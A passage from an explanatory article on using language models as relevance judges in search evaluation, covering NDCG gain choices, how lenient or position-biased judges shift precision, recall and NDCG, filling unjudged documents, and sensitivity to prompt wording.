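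| Grade | Linear | Exponential | Moffat's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice between linear and exponential gains can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A returns a document with grade 3 followed by one with grade 0, and system B returns two documents with grade 2. With linear gains, B wins with a DCG of 2 + 2/1.585, or 3.26, against 3 for A. With exponential gains, A wins with 7, against 3 + 3/1.585, or 4.89, for B. Exponential gains suit a searcher who wants one excellent page, while linear gains give relatively more credit to a system that returns several decent ones.

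Järvelin and Kekäläinen, who invented NDCG, noted in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* (2002) that grades only give an order, and that the distances between them have no fixed meaning. They tried three sets of gains (0, 1, 2, 3; 0, 1, 4, 10; and 0, 1, 10, 100) and wrote that any particular choice is hard to justify. On their own data, the choice made little difference to how the methods compared.

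According to Moffat, a mapping is valid if there is an outside reason for each number. For the paracetamol rubric, the gain could be the share of the questions that a page answers, which gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Linear gains would give a third of full credit to a page with no information about the dose or the interval. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) instead proposes measuring the gains, by setting each grade's gain to the probability that a random user would find a document with that grade relevant. With a model judge, this would automatically reduce the credit for a grade that the model gives too freely.

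Search tools now build some of these choices into their settings. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, can have a language model rate its results. Its *Judgments* page recommends ratings from 0 to 1 for graded measures such as NDCG, and relevant or irrelevant for precision and recall. With the binary setting, the model sets the cutoff for relevance, and the experimenter can't change it later without new ratings. For the numeric setting, the example prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, yet NDCG with linear gains would treat a result rated 0.5 as exactly half as useful as one rated 1.

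### The same errors in three measures

The human assessor graded the five documents in the earlier list 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0, and gave the one missed document a 2. A more lenient model judge grades the five documents 3, 1, 2, 2 and 0 and also gives the missed document a 2. The contributions below use linear gains.

| Position | Human grade | Judge's grade | Human contribution to DCG | Judge's contribution to DCG |
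|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.431 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DCG | | | 4.431 | 5.492 |
| DCG of the ideal order | | | 5.693 | 6.510 |

The judge was off by only one grade on two documents, but these errors raise all three scores for the same system. If grades of 2 and above count as relevant, precision at 5 rises from 0.40 (2/5) to 0.60 (3/5), and recall rises from 0.67 (2/3) to 0.75 (3/4). NDCG at 5 rises from 0.78 to 0.84.

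Precision rises most because the error on the fourth document makes it count as relevant, and each relevant document in a list of five adds 0.20. The error on the second document doesn't affect precision, since neither 0 nor 1 counts as relevant. Recall rises less because the fourth document is added to both the number of relevant documents found and the total number of relevant documents. Both errors affect NDCG, and the error on the second document has more effect because that document is higher in the list. However, the higher grades also raise the DCG of the ideal order, which cancels most of the increase.

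A different line gives a different picture of the same judge.

| Lowest relevant grade | Precision, human | Precision, judge | Recall, human | Recall, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the cutoff at grade 3, the errors disappear, because this judge overrates passages only in the middle of the scale. Models usually showed the same pattern in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, often giving non-relevant passages a middle grade but rarely the top one. A strict cutoff can therefore protect precision from some overrating, but it discards what the rubric records about partial answers.

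The version of NDCG matters as much as the judge. The *nDCG metric* in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, uses exponential gains by default. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided each gain by the logarithm of its position, except at position 1, so in base 2 the second position isn't discounted either. Software also differs in which documents go into the ideal order. OpenSource Connections' *What do nDCG and ERR model in Quepid* (2025) explains that Quepid, a tool for testing search quality, switched to the full set of relevant documents in order to match trec_eval, the standard scoring program.

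| Version of NDCG at 5 | Human grades | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Linear gains | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Exponential gains | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Linear gains, original discount | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Linear gains, ideal order from the five returned documents only | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The human grades alone give NDCG scores from 0.70 to 0.93. An NDCG score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gains, the discount and the source of the ideal order.

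Grades that are too generous can also lower a score. If the judge had kept the five human grades and raised only the missed document from 2 to 3, NDCG would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.70 with linear gains, and from 0.83 to 0.67 with exponential gains. Exponential gains reduce the effect of errors at the bottom of the scale but increase the effect of errors between 2 and 3.

For recall, the direction follows a simple rule. Suppose the system has found *r* of *R* known relevant documents. A generous judge then adds *a* documents that the system returned and *b* that it missed:

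$$\frac{r+a}{R+a+b} > \frac{r}{R} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{r}{R}$$

Recall goes up only if the system found a larger share of the newly accepted documents than of the old ones.

Replacing human labels with model labels can raise or lower a system's scores. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) scored systems with both kinds of label. For a system based on a Cohere embedding model, the model labels raised NDCG at 10 by 29 percent on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, and cut recall at 100 by 43 percent. On TREC-COVID, NDCG fell by 18 percent and recall rose by 183 percent. Recall nearly tripled because, under the model labels, the system missed far fewer relevant documents for each one it found. Scores from human labels are therefore not comparable with scores from model labels.

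### When two systems stay in order

The strict judge in the earlier example kept two systems in order because it treated both alike. A generous judge can do the same, but at a cost. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of the documents that the human assessor calls relevant and 30 percent of the rest, whichever system returned them. A system with a human-judged precision of *p* then has an expected precision of

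$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

Systems with true precision of 0.60 and 0.40 get measured precision of 0.66 and 0.54. The better system still scores higher on average as long as the judge accepts relevant documents at a higher rate than non-relevant ones. But the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, so the experimenter needs more queries to separate two close systems.

The order can change when the rates differ between systems, as they did for the earlier judge whose errors all favoured system B. This could easily happen if one system's irrelevant results look like answers while the other's are obviously off topic. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Carterette and Soboroff in which systematic assessor errors changed the order of systems although agreement on labels stayed high.

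*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* describes its shifts as uniform enough to preserve the order, but its figures are a reason for some caution. On the FinRAG-V collection, the model labels raised NDCG by 30 percent for the Cohere system and by 76 percent for one using an OpenAI embedding model. With shifts like these, the second system could score up to 26 percent lower than the first before the shift and still score higher after it.

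On a single query, precision and recall at the same cutoff always put systems in the same order. Recall is precision multiplied by the length of the list and divided by the number of relevant documents, and both of those numbers are the same for every system. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) makes this point in terms of measurement scales. The orders can differ only after averaging over queries, because each relevant document adds more to recall when a query has few of them. If a judge wrongly accepts one returned document, recall rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on a query with two relevant documents, but only from 10/20 to 11/21 on a query with twenty. Precision rises by the same amount on both.

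This may explain a result from the Brazilian audit court data. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems with human labels and with six sets of model labels. Kendall's tau between the human-label ranking and the model-label rankings was 0.81 to 0.92 for NDCG at 10, 0.79 to 0.87 for precision at 10 and 0.77 to 0.85 for recall at 10. The collection averages only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so one relevant document entering or leaving the top ten changes recall by about 0.15. They advise against using model judges for precision or recall, but that advice is too strong for a test with 46 queries and eight systems that were variants of one keyword method.

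Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, found the opposite pattern on the 2020 Deep Learning data. With GPT-4o and UMBRELA's prompt, the correlation with the human order was 0.88 for precision and recall at 10 and 0.83 for NDCG at 10. They converted the model's grades to yes or no, which removes one of NDCG's advantages, and compared the orders query by query. No measure is safest in general, so experimenters need to test a judge on the measure they plan to report.

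### Documents that nobody graded

Every calculation so far assumed that all six documents had grades. Now suppose the third document in the list, which deserves a 2, never entered the pool because only this new system found it. It then counts as not relevant, and under the human grades, precision falls from 0.40 to 0.20, recall from 0.67 to 0.50 and NDCG from 0.78 to 0.72.

A small share of missing labels can greatly distort a ranking of systems by recall. In the Brazilian study, two of the four human annotators left 11 and 12 percent of the pairs without a grade. Fernandes and colleagues ranked systems by recall using one annotator's labels at a time, and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's averaged labels. Tau was 0.30 and 0.16 for these two annotators, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for the two who graded nearly everything. Differences in taste may explain part of the gap.

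The risk is greatest when a query has many relevant documents. In the 2021 Deep Learning track, assessors ran out of time before finding all the relevant documents, which made NDCG at 10 unreliable for new systems. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that grading probably stopped too early if more than 40 percent of a query's graded documents are relevant. This rule is based on tests that left out some of the runs.

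Recall can also look perfect because the model grades only documents that the search system returned. OpenSearch sends the model only the top results of the chosen search configurations, ten per query by default. If an experimenter grades the top ten from a single configuration, every known relevant document is in that top ten, so recall at 10 is 1 for every query with at least one relevant result. Adding other configurations helps, but recall still misses relevant documents outside their combined top results. *SAGE* has a similar limit, since its version of recall counts only good documents that the system retrieved at some stage.

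### Filling the gaps with model grades

A model judge can grade the missing documents for a few cents, and this looked very promising in early tests. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) deleted 90 percent of the human judgments with grades 1 to 3 from three years of Deep Learning data. They showed a model two examples of each grade, had it grade the passages whose judgments they had deleted, and ranked the systems again by NDCG at 10. The table gives tau between the new rankings and those from the complete human judgments.

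| Year of the data | Gaps filled by GPT-3.5 | Gaps filled by Vicuña-7B, a small open model | Gaps counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 2020 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Even these old models did far better than counting missing grades as zero, but the test was easier than the real task. The zeros that people had assigned were kept, so the model graded only passages that people had considered at least related. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model accepts too many non-relevant documents. The grades were also deleted at random, which affected all systems, whereas real missing grades are concentrated in the results of new systems.

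In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which a new run returns documents that no human has judged. They used 28 runs from a 2023 TREC track on conversational search. For each run, they removed the human judgments of documents that no other run had returned, had GPT-3.5 fill the gaps, and measured how far the run moved from its rank under human labels. Runs with more gaps in their top ten moved further. GPT-3.5 graded the missing documents more generously than the human assessors had, which helped only the new run because no other run had returned those documents. With a Llama model whose labels were closer to the human ones, runs with more gaps did not tend to move further.

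This can happen with the judge whose acceptance rates are 90 and 30 percent. Suppose a new system has a human-judged precision of 0.40 and an old one has 0.50. Humans have labeled all of the old system's documents but only some of the new system's, and the new system's unlabeled documents are as likely to be relevant as its labeled ones.

| Treatment of the new system's ungraded documents | New system, half ungraded | New system, 80% ungraded | Old system |
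|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not relevant | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Model grades only these | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Model grades everything for both systems | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Filling in missing grades with model labels gives scores much closer to the true ones than counting them as zero, but once the model has labeled about 71 percent of the new system's documents, the worse system scores higher. Grading every document with the model inflates both systems' scores but keeps their order. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also recommend regrading the whole pool with one judge when a new system has many missing grades. When GPT-3.5 graded their entire pool, the order of the runs by NDCG at 5 had a tau of 0.85 with the human order, even though kappa between the model's labels and the human labels was only 0.27.

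Mixing human and model labels does less harm when every system has a similar mixture. Gienapp and colleagues kept a sample of 256 human judgments per query and had models grade the rest of the pool, so the documents without human judgments were not confined to one system. When those documents were counted as zero, the order of systems by NDCG at 10 had a correlation of 0.33 with the order from human judgments, compared with 0.83 when GPT-4o graded them. They concluded that the models were lenient, but about equally so for all systems.

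Gienapp and colleagues prefer instead to keep the human judgments and use them to train a small ranking model for each query that imitates the query's assessor. With 256 judgments per query, this raised the correlation to 0.89 at a depth of 10. At a depth of 50, it reached 0.97, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. The method needs at least about 100 human judgments per query, so it suits an existing collection better than a new one. They stress that whichever method fills the gaps, the old systems must also be rescored with the expanded labels.

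Using one judge throughout is simpler. TREC RAG's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released* is a public example, with UMBRELA grades for all 301 test topics. Later systems will still return ungraded documents, but the experimenter can grade these with the same model and prompt as long as the model remains available.

A good rubric makes those missing grades matter less. Keller and colleagues removed documents that only one research group had contributed from sets of model labels, then checked whether the order of systems changed. The order changed most with labels from judges that saw only the query, especially when the measure went deeper than the top ten. Such judges label more documents relevant, which probably leaves more of those documents for each new system to find.

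Mixed labels can also arise from a software setting. OpenSearch lets a user reuse ratings from up to five existing lists and sends only the unrated pairs to the model. This saves money and is safe if the same judge produced all the lists. If one list holds human ratings, the new system may be the only one with model grades. The scales may also differ, since the documentation's example of imported ratings runs from 0 to 3 and the model's numeric ratings run from 0 to 1. A document with the model's top rating could then earn the same gain as one that a person graded 1 out of 3.

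## Asking the model to compare results or score a whole ranking

When a model grades one document at a time, its grades can't show that five documents repeat the same fact, or which of two good documents is better if both deserve a 3. An experimenter can instead show the model two documents, a batch of documents, two ranked lists or one complete list. The table compares these formats for one query, ten systems that each return ten results, and a pool of 100 documents.

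| Format | What goes in with the query | What comes out | Calls | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | One document | A grade | 100 | How the document compares with others |
| Two documents | Two documents | The better one, or a tie | 9,900 for every pair in both orders | Whether the winner is any good |
| Batch | Ten documents | A grade for each | 10 | Documents in other batches |
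| Two ranked lists | The top ten of two systems | The better list, or a tie | 90 for every pair of systems in both orders | Good documents that both systems missed |
| One ranked list | The top ten of one system | One or more scores | 10 | Good documents that the system missed |

The longer formats need more computation than the call counts suggest, because a prompt with two top-ten lists contains twenty documents. List verdicts are also harder to reuse than document grades. A document keeps its grade when a new system retrieves it, but a list verdict applies only to that exact list, so every change to a ranking requires new calls.

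### Choosing between two documents

In pairwise judging, the model reads the query and two documents and picks the more relevant document. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, had GPT-4o judge each pair twice, with the documents in opposite orders. A document won if the model picked it both times, and otherwise the pair was a tie. Each document's score was the number of pairs it won. Comparing every pair would have cost too much, so they sampled fewer than seven pairs per document. For a pool of 100 documents, that means up to 1,400 calls, compared with 100 for grading each document once.

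The result is an order, with no information about how good the documents are. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, makes the reason clear. It gives each document a strength *s* and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two documents' strengths. Adding 5 to the strength of every document for a query changes no predictions, so the comparisons can't show whether a query's ten results are all excellent or all poor.

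Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues at Cohere, which sells search models, measured how much this matters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). Their judge scored ten documents at a time, and they kept only the differences between the scores. Across queries, the documents' average strength had a correlation of 0.54 with their average human grade. They then had the judge answer five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query, and used the answers to put all the queries on one scale. This raised the correlation to 0.80. An experimenter who wants to compute NDCG from pairwise judgments therefore needs some absolute grading as well.

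### How the document-level methods compare

Arabzadeh and Clarke compared pairwise judging with four other methods, all using GPT-4o. One method gave yes-or-no labels, and another, UMBRELA, used four grades. The other two checked each document against a list. Exam used ten questions generated from the query alone, while AutoNuggetizer used up to 20 facts drawn from documents already judged relevant, so it depended on human labels in this comparison.

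The first test used pairs of documents with different human grades and counted how often each method ordered them as the human grades did. When one document had the highest human grade for the query and the other was non-relevant, pairwise judging agreed with the human order 91 percent of the time, UMBRELA 79 percent and AutoNuggetizer 77 percent. Agreement for pairwise judging fell to 71 percent when the second document was partly relevant. Part of its lead probably comes from the scoring, because a method that gives both documents the same grade gets no credit for the pair, even though a tie is a much smaller error than a reversal. The yes-or-no judge tied on 77 percent of the harder pairs.

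The second test checked whether each method ranks search systems as human grades do. Pairwise judgments don't provide the gain values that NDCG needs, so Arabzadeh and Clarke scored each system by how closely its list matched the nearest ideal order, with more weight on the top of the list. The table shows tau between the resulting order of systems and the order produced by NDCG at 10 with human grades.

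| Source of the ideal order | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| UMBRELA grades | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Exam, best-answered question | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AutoNuggetizer, all facts with partial credit | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The first row is a practical ceiling because it shows how well the new measure reproduces the NDCG order when humans assign the grades. Pairwise judging came close to that ceiling in 2019 but fell well short in 2021. The fact-based scores also depended heavily on how Arabzadeh and Clarke added them up. In 2020, AutoNuggetizer's tau was 0.87 when every fact counted and 0.69 when only essential, fully supported facts counted.

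These results favour ordinary grading for ordering systems by quality, and it is also cheaper. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that the comparison may be slightly unfair to pairwise judging because the target order comes from graded labels. They suggest combining the two methods by having a person check the UMBRELA grades that contradict the model's pairwise choices.

### Grading documents in a batch

Batch grading takes fewer calls and still gives every document a grade, so a script can calculate any of the usual measures. The model can also compare documents before grading them, but this doesn't reliably improve the grades. Godfrey and colleagues had four models from 2024 grade documents one at a time and in lists, on ten datasets. In 10 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, at least one of their two list methods separated relevant from non-relevant documents significantly better than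 single grading. In 17 combinations, both list methods were significantly worse. Their lists overlapped so that the model could also sort long rankings, and this approach used about 3.4 times as many tokens as single grading. But on two private collections of tax and accounting documents, sorting in lists gave better rankings with every model.

Grading documents in a batch also lets one document affect another's grade. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track. Each batch ended with documents that human assessors had graded 2, and these were the same whether the documents before them were all 3s or all 0s. With eight documents in each part, GPT-4o's grades for the final documents averaged 1.29 over the ten queries when they followed 3s and 2.06 when they followed 0s. Human assessors show the same effect,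 known as threshold priming, in which good early documents raise the standard for later ones.

The effect varied by model and query. With four documents in each part, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models all graded more strictly after good documents. With eight, the larger Llama 2 model graded more leniently after good documents on several queries. All four models are now old, so the size of the shift may be very different in current models.

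This could bias a comparison of search systems if each batch contains one system's results in ranked order. A system with excellent results at the top would get lower grades for the rest of its list, while a system with a poor start would get higher ones, shrinking the measured gap between them. Shuffling the documents from all the systems together removes the link between a system and its place in the batch. Chen and colleagues also recommend grading the same documents several times in random orders.

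### Position bias when the judge chooses between two items

A judge comparing two items may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this position bias in 21 models by showing them pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half of the time. The table shows how far some of the judges were from one half.

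| Judge | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58 percent of the time. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in models that had it, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

The distance can be near zero even when order affects a judge's verdicts, because the judge can favour the first item on some pairs and the second on others. Counting the verdicts that change after a swap catches both kinds of bias. Across 16 of the judges, the median share of verdicts that changed was 9 percent for the chatbot answers and 17 percent for a harder set that included mathematics and coding.

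Rates have been much higher on some other material. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertisements and found an average error rate of 31 percent after swapping. The best judge had a rate of 24 percent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 56 percent of the pairs in one dataset.

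A model can have little position bias on one task and a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.041 from neutral in the tests by Norman and colleagues. *BayesJudge* (2026) used pairs of summaries and found 908 on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one. An experimenter therefore has to measure position bias on search results like the ones in the evaluation.

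*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested judges on texts that people had already ranked. Swapping the order of two texts changed the verdict mostly when the texts were close together in the human ranking. Judges with more inconsistent verdicts didn't reliably produce worse rankings. This supports the rule of treating an inconsistent verdict as a tie, since many of those pairs are nearly equal.

The rule also keeps position bias from skewing a comparison of systems. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and the judge chooses by position instead of content on 30 percent of queries. If B is always in the favoured position, it wins that 30 percent and half of the remaining 70 percent, or 65 percent in total. If the judge sees both orders and inconsistent verdicts count as ties, each system wins 35 percent and the other 30 percent are ties. Assigning positions at random takes half as many calls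 and also gives the systems equal win rates on average, but 30 percent of the individual verdicts still reflect position instead of content.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias the way swapping the order of the options does. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, because it made the same position-based choices each time.

### Choosing between two ranked lists

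Comparing two complete lists comes closer to answering what a search team wants to know, and it takes only two calls per query for a pair of systems. Schmidt and colleagues used this format to check their new version of NDCG. They collected 800 cases in which the new and ordinary versions favoured different top-ten lists, and showed both lists to three models in both orders. In 656 cases, at least two of the models consistently chose the same list, and in 78 percent of these they chose the one the new version favoured. GLM-5.3-Flash usually chose that list in either order, but did so more often when it came first (79 percent) than when it came second (69 percent).

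The judges had more trouble when the lists differed only in order. In another test, Schmidt and colleagues made 100 pairs of lists. The two lists in each pair contained the same ten documents, with small rearrangements among those that had tied on a rubric. The three models reached a consistent majority verdict on only 50 pairs. Comparing lists is therefore a weak way to test a change that only slightly adjusts the ranking.

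People can also be poor judges of lists. Two of the paper's authors compared a sample of the lists and preferred the new version's 79 percent of the time, about as often as the models did. But they chose the new version's list 89 percent of the time when it was longer and only 53 percent when it was shorter. Length affected the models' choices much less: they chose the new version's list 76 percent of the time when it was longer and 81 percent when it was shorter.

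QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, added a language model that reorders the properties its search engine has retrieved. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Guedes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model judge compared the top five properties before and after reordering in 3,944 logged searches. The judge preferred the reordered list in 95 percent of them.

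The lists had no labels showing which system produced them, but the judge could still have favoured a list because of its position, and Ntimane and colleagues don't report swapping the order. Even so, position bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large preference. If the reordered list was always in the favoured position and the judge chose by position in 30 percent of searches, that list would still have had to win 93 percent of the remaining searches to reach 95 percent overall.

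The paper reports no human check of the judge's verdicts on lists, which is a larger gap. People did check the judge on a different task, deciding whether a single property matched a query, and agreed with it on 96 percent of 1,000 pairs. That doesn't show whether house hunters would choose the same lists. The instructions for both the reordering model and the judge covered fixed requirements, softer preferences and value for money, so the 95 percent may mainly reflect that the reordering model followed its prompt. That figure also counts slight and large improvements equally.

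A live experiment gives better evidence that the reordering helped, because the reordering raised the click-through rate by 5.3 percent and scheduled visits by 4.8 percent. These are average effects on behaviour, so they can't confirm that 95 percent of searches improved. To test that figure, people would have to compare the original and reordered lists for a sample of the same searches without knowing which was which.

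### Scoring one complete list

A judge can also score one list by itself, which takes a single call per query and system. The sample rubric below uses the earlier example of a parent looking for a toddler's paracetamol dose. The parent now has three questions: how much to give, how long to wait between doses, and how many doses are allowed in a day. The judge receives this description and the top five results in order, with site names and dates. A result is useful if it answers at least one of the questions, is safe, and comes from a health service or pharmacist in the parent's country.

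| Score | Useful results (resembles precision) | Needs covered (resembles recall) | Best results first (resembles NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None are useful | The useful results answer no question | No result is useful |
| 1 | Fewer than half are useful | They answer one question | Some results are useful, but the first is not |
| 2 | At least half are useful, but not all | They answer two questions | The first is useful, but a weaker result stands above a better one |
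| 3 | All are useful | They answer all three | No result stands above a better one |

The middle column can reveal a problem that document grades miss. Suppose all five results give the correct amount and nothing else. Precision is 1, and NDCG is also 1 if the pool contains nothing better. The list gets a 3 for useful results and a 3 for order, but only a 1 for coverage, because the parent still doesn't know when to give the next dose. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of NDCG, with an example of a set of documents that scores perfectly even though they repeat each other, conflict on a fact and leave out key information.

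These scores are impressions of a list, so an experimenter shouldn't report them as precision, recall or NDCG. The first score is the closest to the real measure, but a list gets a 2 whether three or four of its five results are useful.

Recall falls whenever the system misses a relevant document, but the coverage score doesn't fall if that document only repeats an answer already in the list. Coverage does fall when the list leaves a question unanswered, even if no document in the collection answers it. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between a page the search engine missed and a page that doesn't exist.

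The order score doesn't apply NDCG's discounts. For the earlier list with human grades of 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the first two documents lowers NDCG from 0.78 to 0.58, while swapping the third and fourth lowers it only to 0.77. The order score falls from 2 to 1 after the first swap but doesn't change after the second. Orderings of these five documents that score 2 on the rubric can have an NDCG anywhere from 0.63 to 0.82. The judge also can't account for the sixth document, which the system missed. A current model could calculate NDCG if the prompt supplied the formula and the missing grades, but a script can do that more reliably from batch grades.

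A judge can find some omissions if it has a reference, such as a list of known good documents or a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues used correct answers. They had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write specific questions from each query and its reference answer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro merged the two lists and scored each retrieved set on these questions from 0 to 4. The questions covered nine qualities, including redundancy, conflict and completeness, but none concerned the order of the documents. The best system for short answers earned about 46 percent of the available points. Across systems, the scores correlated at 0.92 with the quality of answers written from the documents, which suggests that they measured something useful. But the judge doesn't count a correct fact as missing if the reference answer leaves it out.

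Order effects are harder to remove when the model scores a whole ranking than in the other formats, because shuffling the results would change the ranking it has to score. If strong early results make later ones look weaker, as in batch grading, a list may seem better ordered than it is.

An experimenter can still vary the order of the rubric's criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rubric prompts that used a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, switching between the two changed the highest-ranked candidate in 21 to 38 percent of cases, even though this judge had the least position bias in the study. The candidates were chatbot answers and summaries, so the rate for search results may differ.

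Editing a list and scoring it again tests whether the judge scores useful results, coverage and order separately. Reversing a list that earned a 3 for order should lower that score (unless all the results are equally good) and leave the other two unchanged. Replacing the only page that answers one of the questions with a copy of another useful page should lower coverage by one point and leave the score for useful results unchanged.

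## How much the wording of the prompt changes the grades

Two engineers who want the same judgment from a model will write different prompts, and the model will grade some documents differently as a result. Such prompts, which may differ in wording or design, are prompt variants. Switching variants can also make the model stricter or more lenient overall, or change which search system scores highest. Most experiments on wording measure agreement on grades, although search teams usually care more about which system scores highest.

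### Grades, strictness and the order of systems

Suppose three systems each return four different documents, with none in common, and a script ranks the systems by mean grade. The table shows a judge's grades under three wordings of the prompt. The grades under the original wording match the human assessor's exactly.

| Wording | System A | System B | System C | Mean grade | Kappa with human | Tau with human |
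|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Stricter | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.92 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Uneven | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.83 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The stricter wording lowers every grade above 0 by one. Eleven of the twelve grades no longer match the human ones, so kappa falls below zero. All three systems' scores fall, but A still ranks above B and B above C, so tau stays at 1. The uneven wording changes only four grades and leaves the mean unchanged, but it favours B over A and so swaps the top two systems.

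Real shifts are rarely this even. A document with a grade of 0 can't fall further, so stricter wording lowers the score of a system with poor results less than that of a system with good results. In the example, B's lead over C shrinks from 1 to 0.75. Systems with nearly equal scores can swap ranks as a result, which lowers tau slightly.

The entries in the LLMJudge challenge fit this pattern. *LLMJudge* (2024) reports that seven groups submitted 39 sets of labels. Most sets had a similar tau with the human order of systems, but their kappas varied much more. The entries differed in models, methods and prompts, so they don't show how much of the variation came from wording. The test set was also small, with 25 queries, ten of them written by language models (*Judging the Judges*, 2025).

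### Forty-two wordings of one good prompt

Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by rewriting one template's instructions 42 times without changing its design. The original, the best template from their TREC-Robust experiments, had a kappa of 0.64 with the assessors. On the same 3,000 pairs of queries and documents, the paraphrases had kappas from 0.50 to 0.72.

In the original prompt, grade 2 meant "highly relevant, very helpful for this query". A paraphrase that reached 0.72 used "no match", "some match" and "great match" for the three grades. Both prompts included an instruction for the judge to imagine writing a report on the topic. Thomas and colleagues found no consistent effect of prompt length, and couldn't tell from reading the prompts which ones would do well or why.

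The assessors marked two thirds of the documents in the sample as relevant. If the judge also marked two thirds as relevant under both wordings, a kappa of 0.50 means that it agreed with the assessors on 78 percent of the pairs, and a kappa of 0.72 means that it agreed on 88 percent, or about 290 more pairs.

Thomas and colleagues repeated their split-half test with the paraphrases. The paraphrase that did best on the first half beat the original prompt on the second half in 989 of 1,000 trials, and the same paraphrase came first in 838 of them. Its advantage was therefore stable on this data and not due to luck in the choice of documents, though nobody could explain it.

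These results, like the template results, come from an early GPT-4, and the range for current models could be much narrower. Thomas and colleagues also didn't use the paraphrases to rank search systems. The best wordings may have made the model better at recognising relevant documents, or they may only have brought its strictness closer to the assessors'.

The same change in strictness can also have a larger effect on kappa in a normal pool, where relevant documents are rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its results because kappa can be low when nearly all labels are the same, even if two judges agree on almost everything. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of relevant documents, and a new wording raises the share of non-relevant documents it accepts from 10 to 20 percent.

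| Share of documents that are relevant | Kappa, original wording | Kappa, more lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent, as in the sample | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 6 percent, as in the full collection | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The judge behaves identically in both rows, but its kappa falls more than twice as far in the second.

### Seventy-two prompts by different writers

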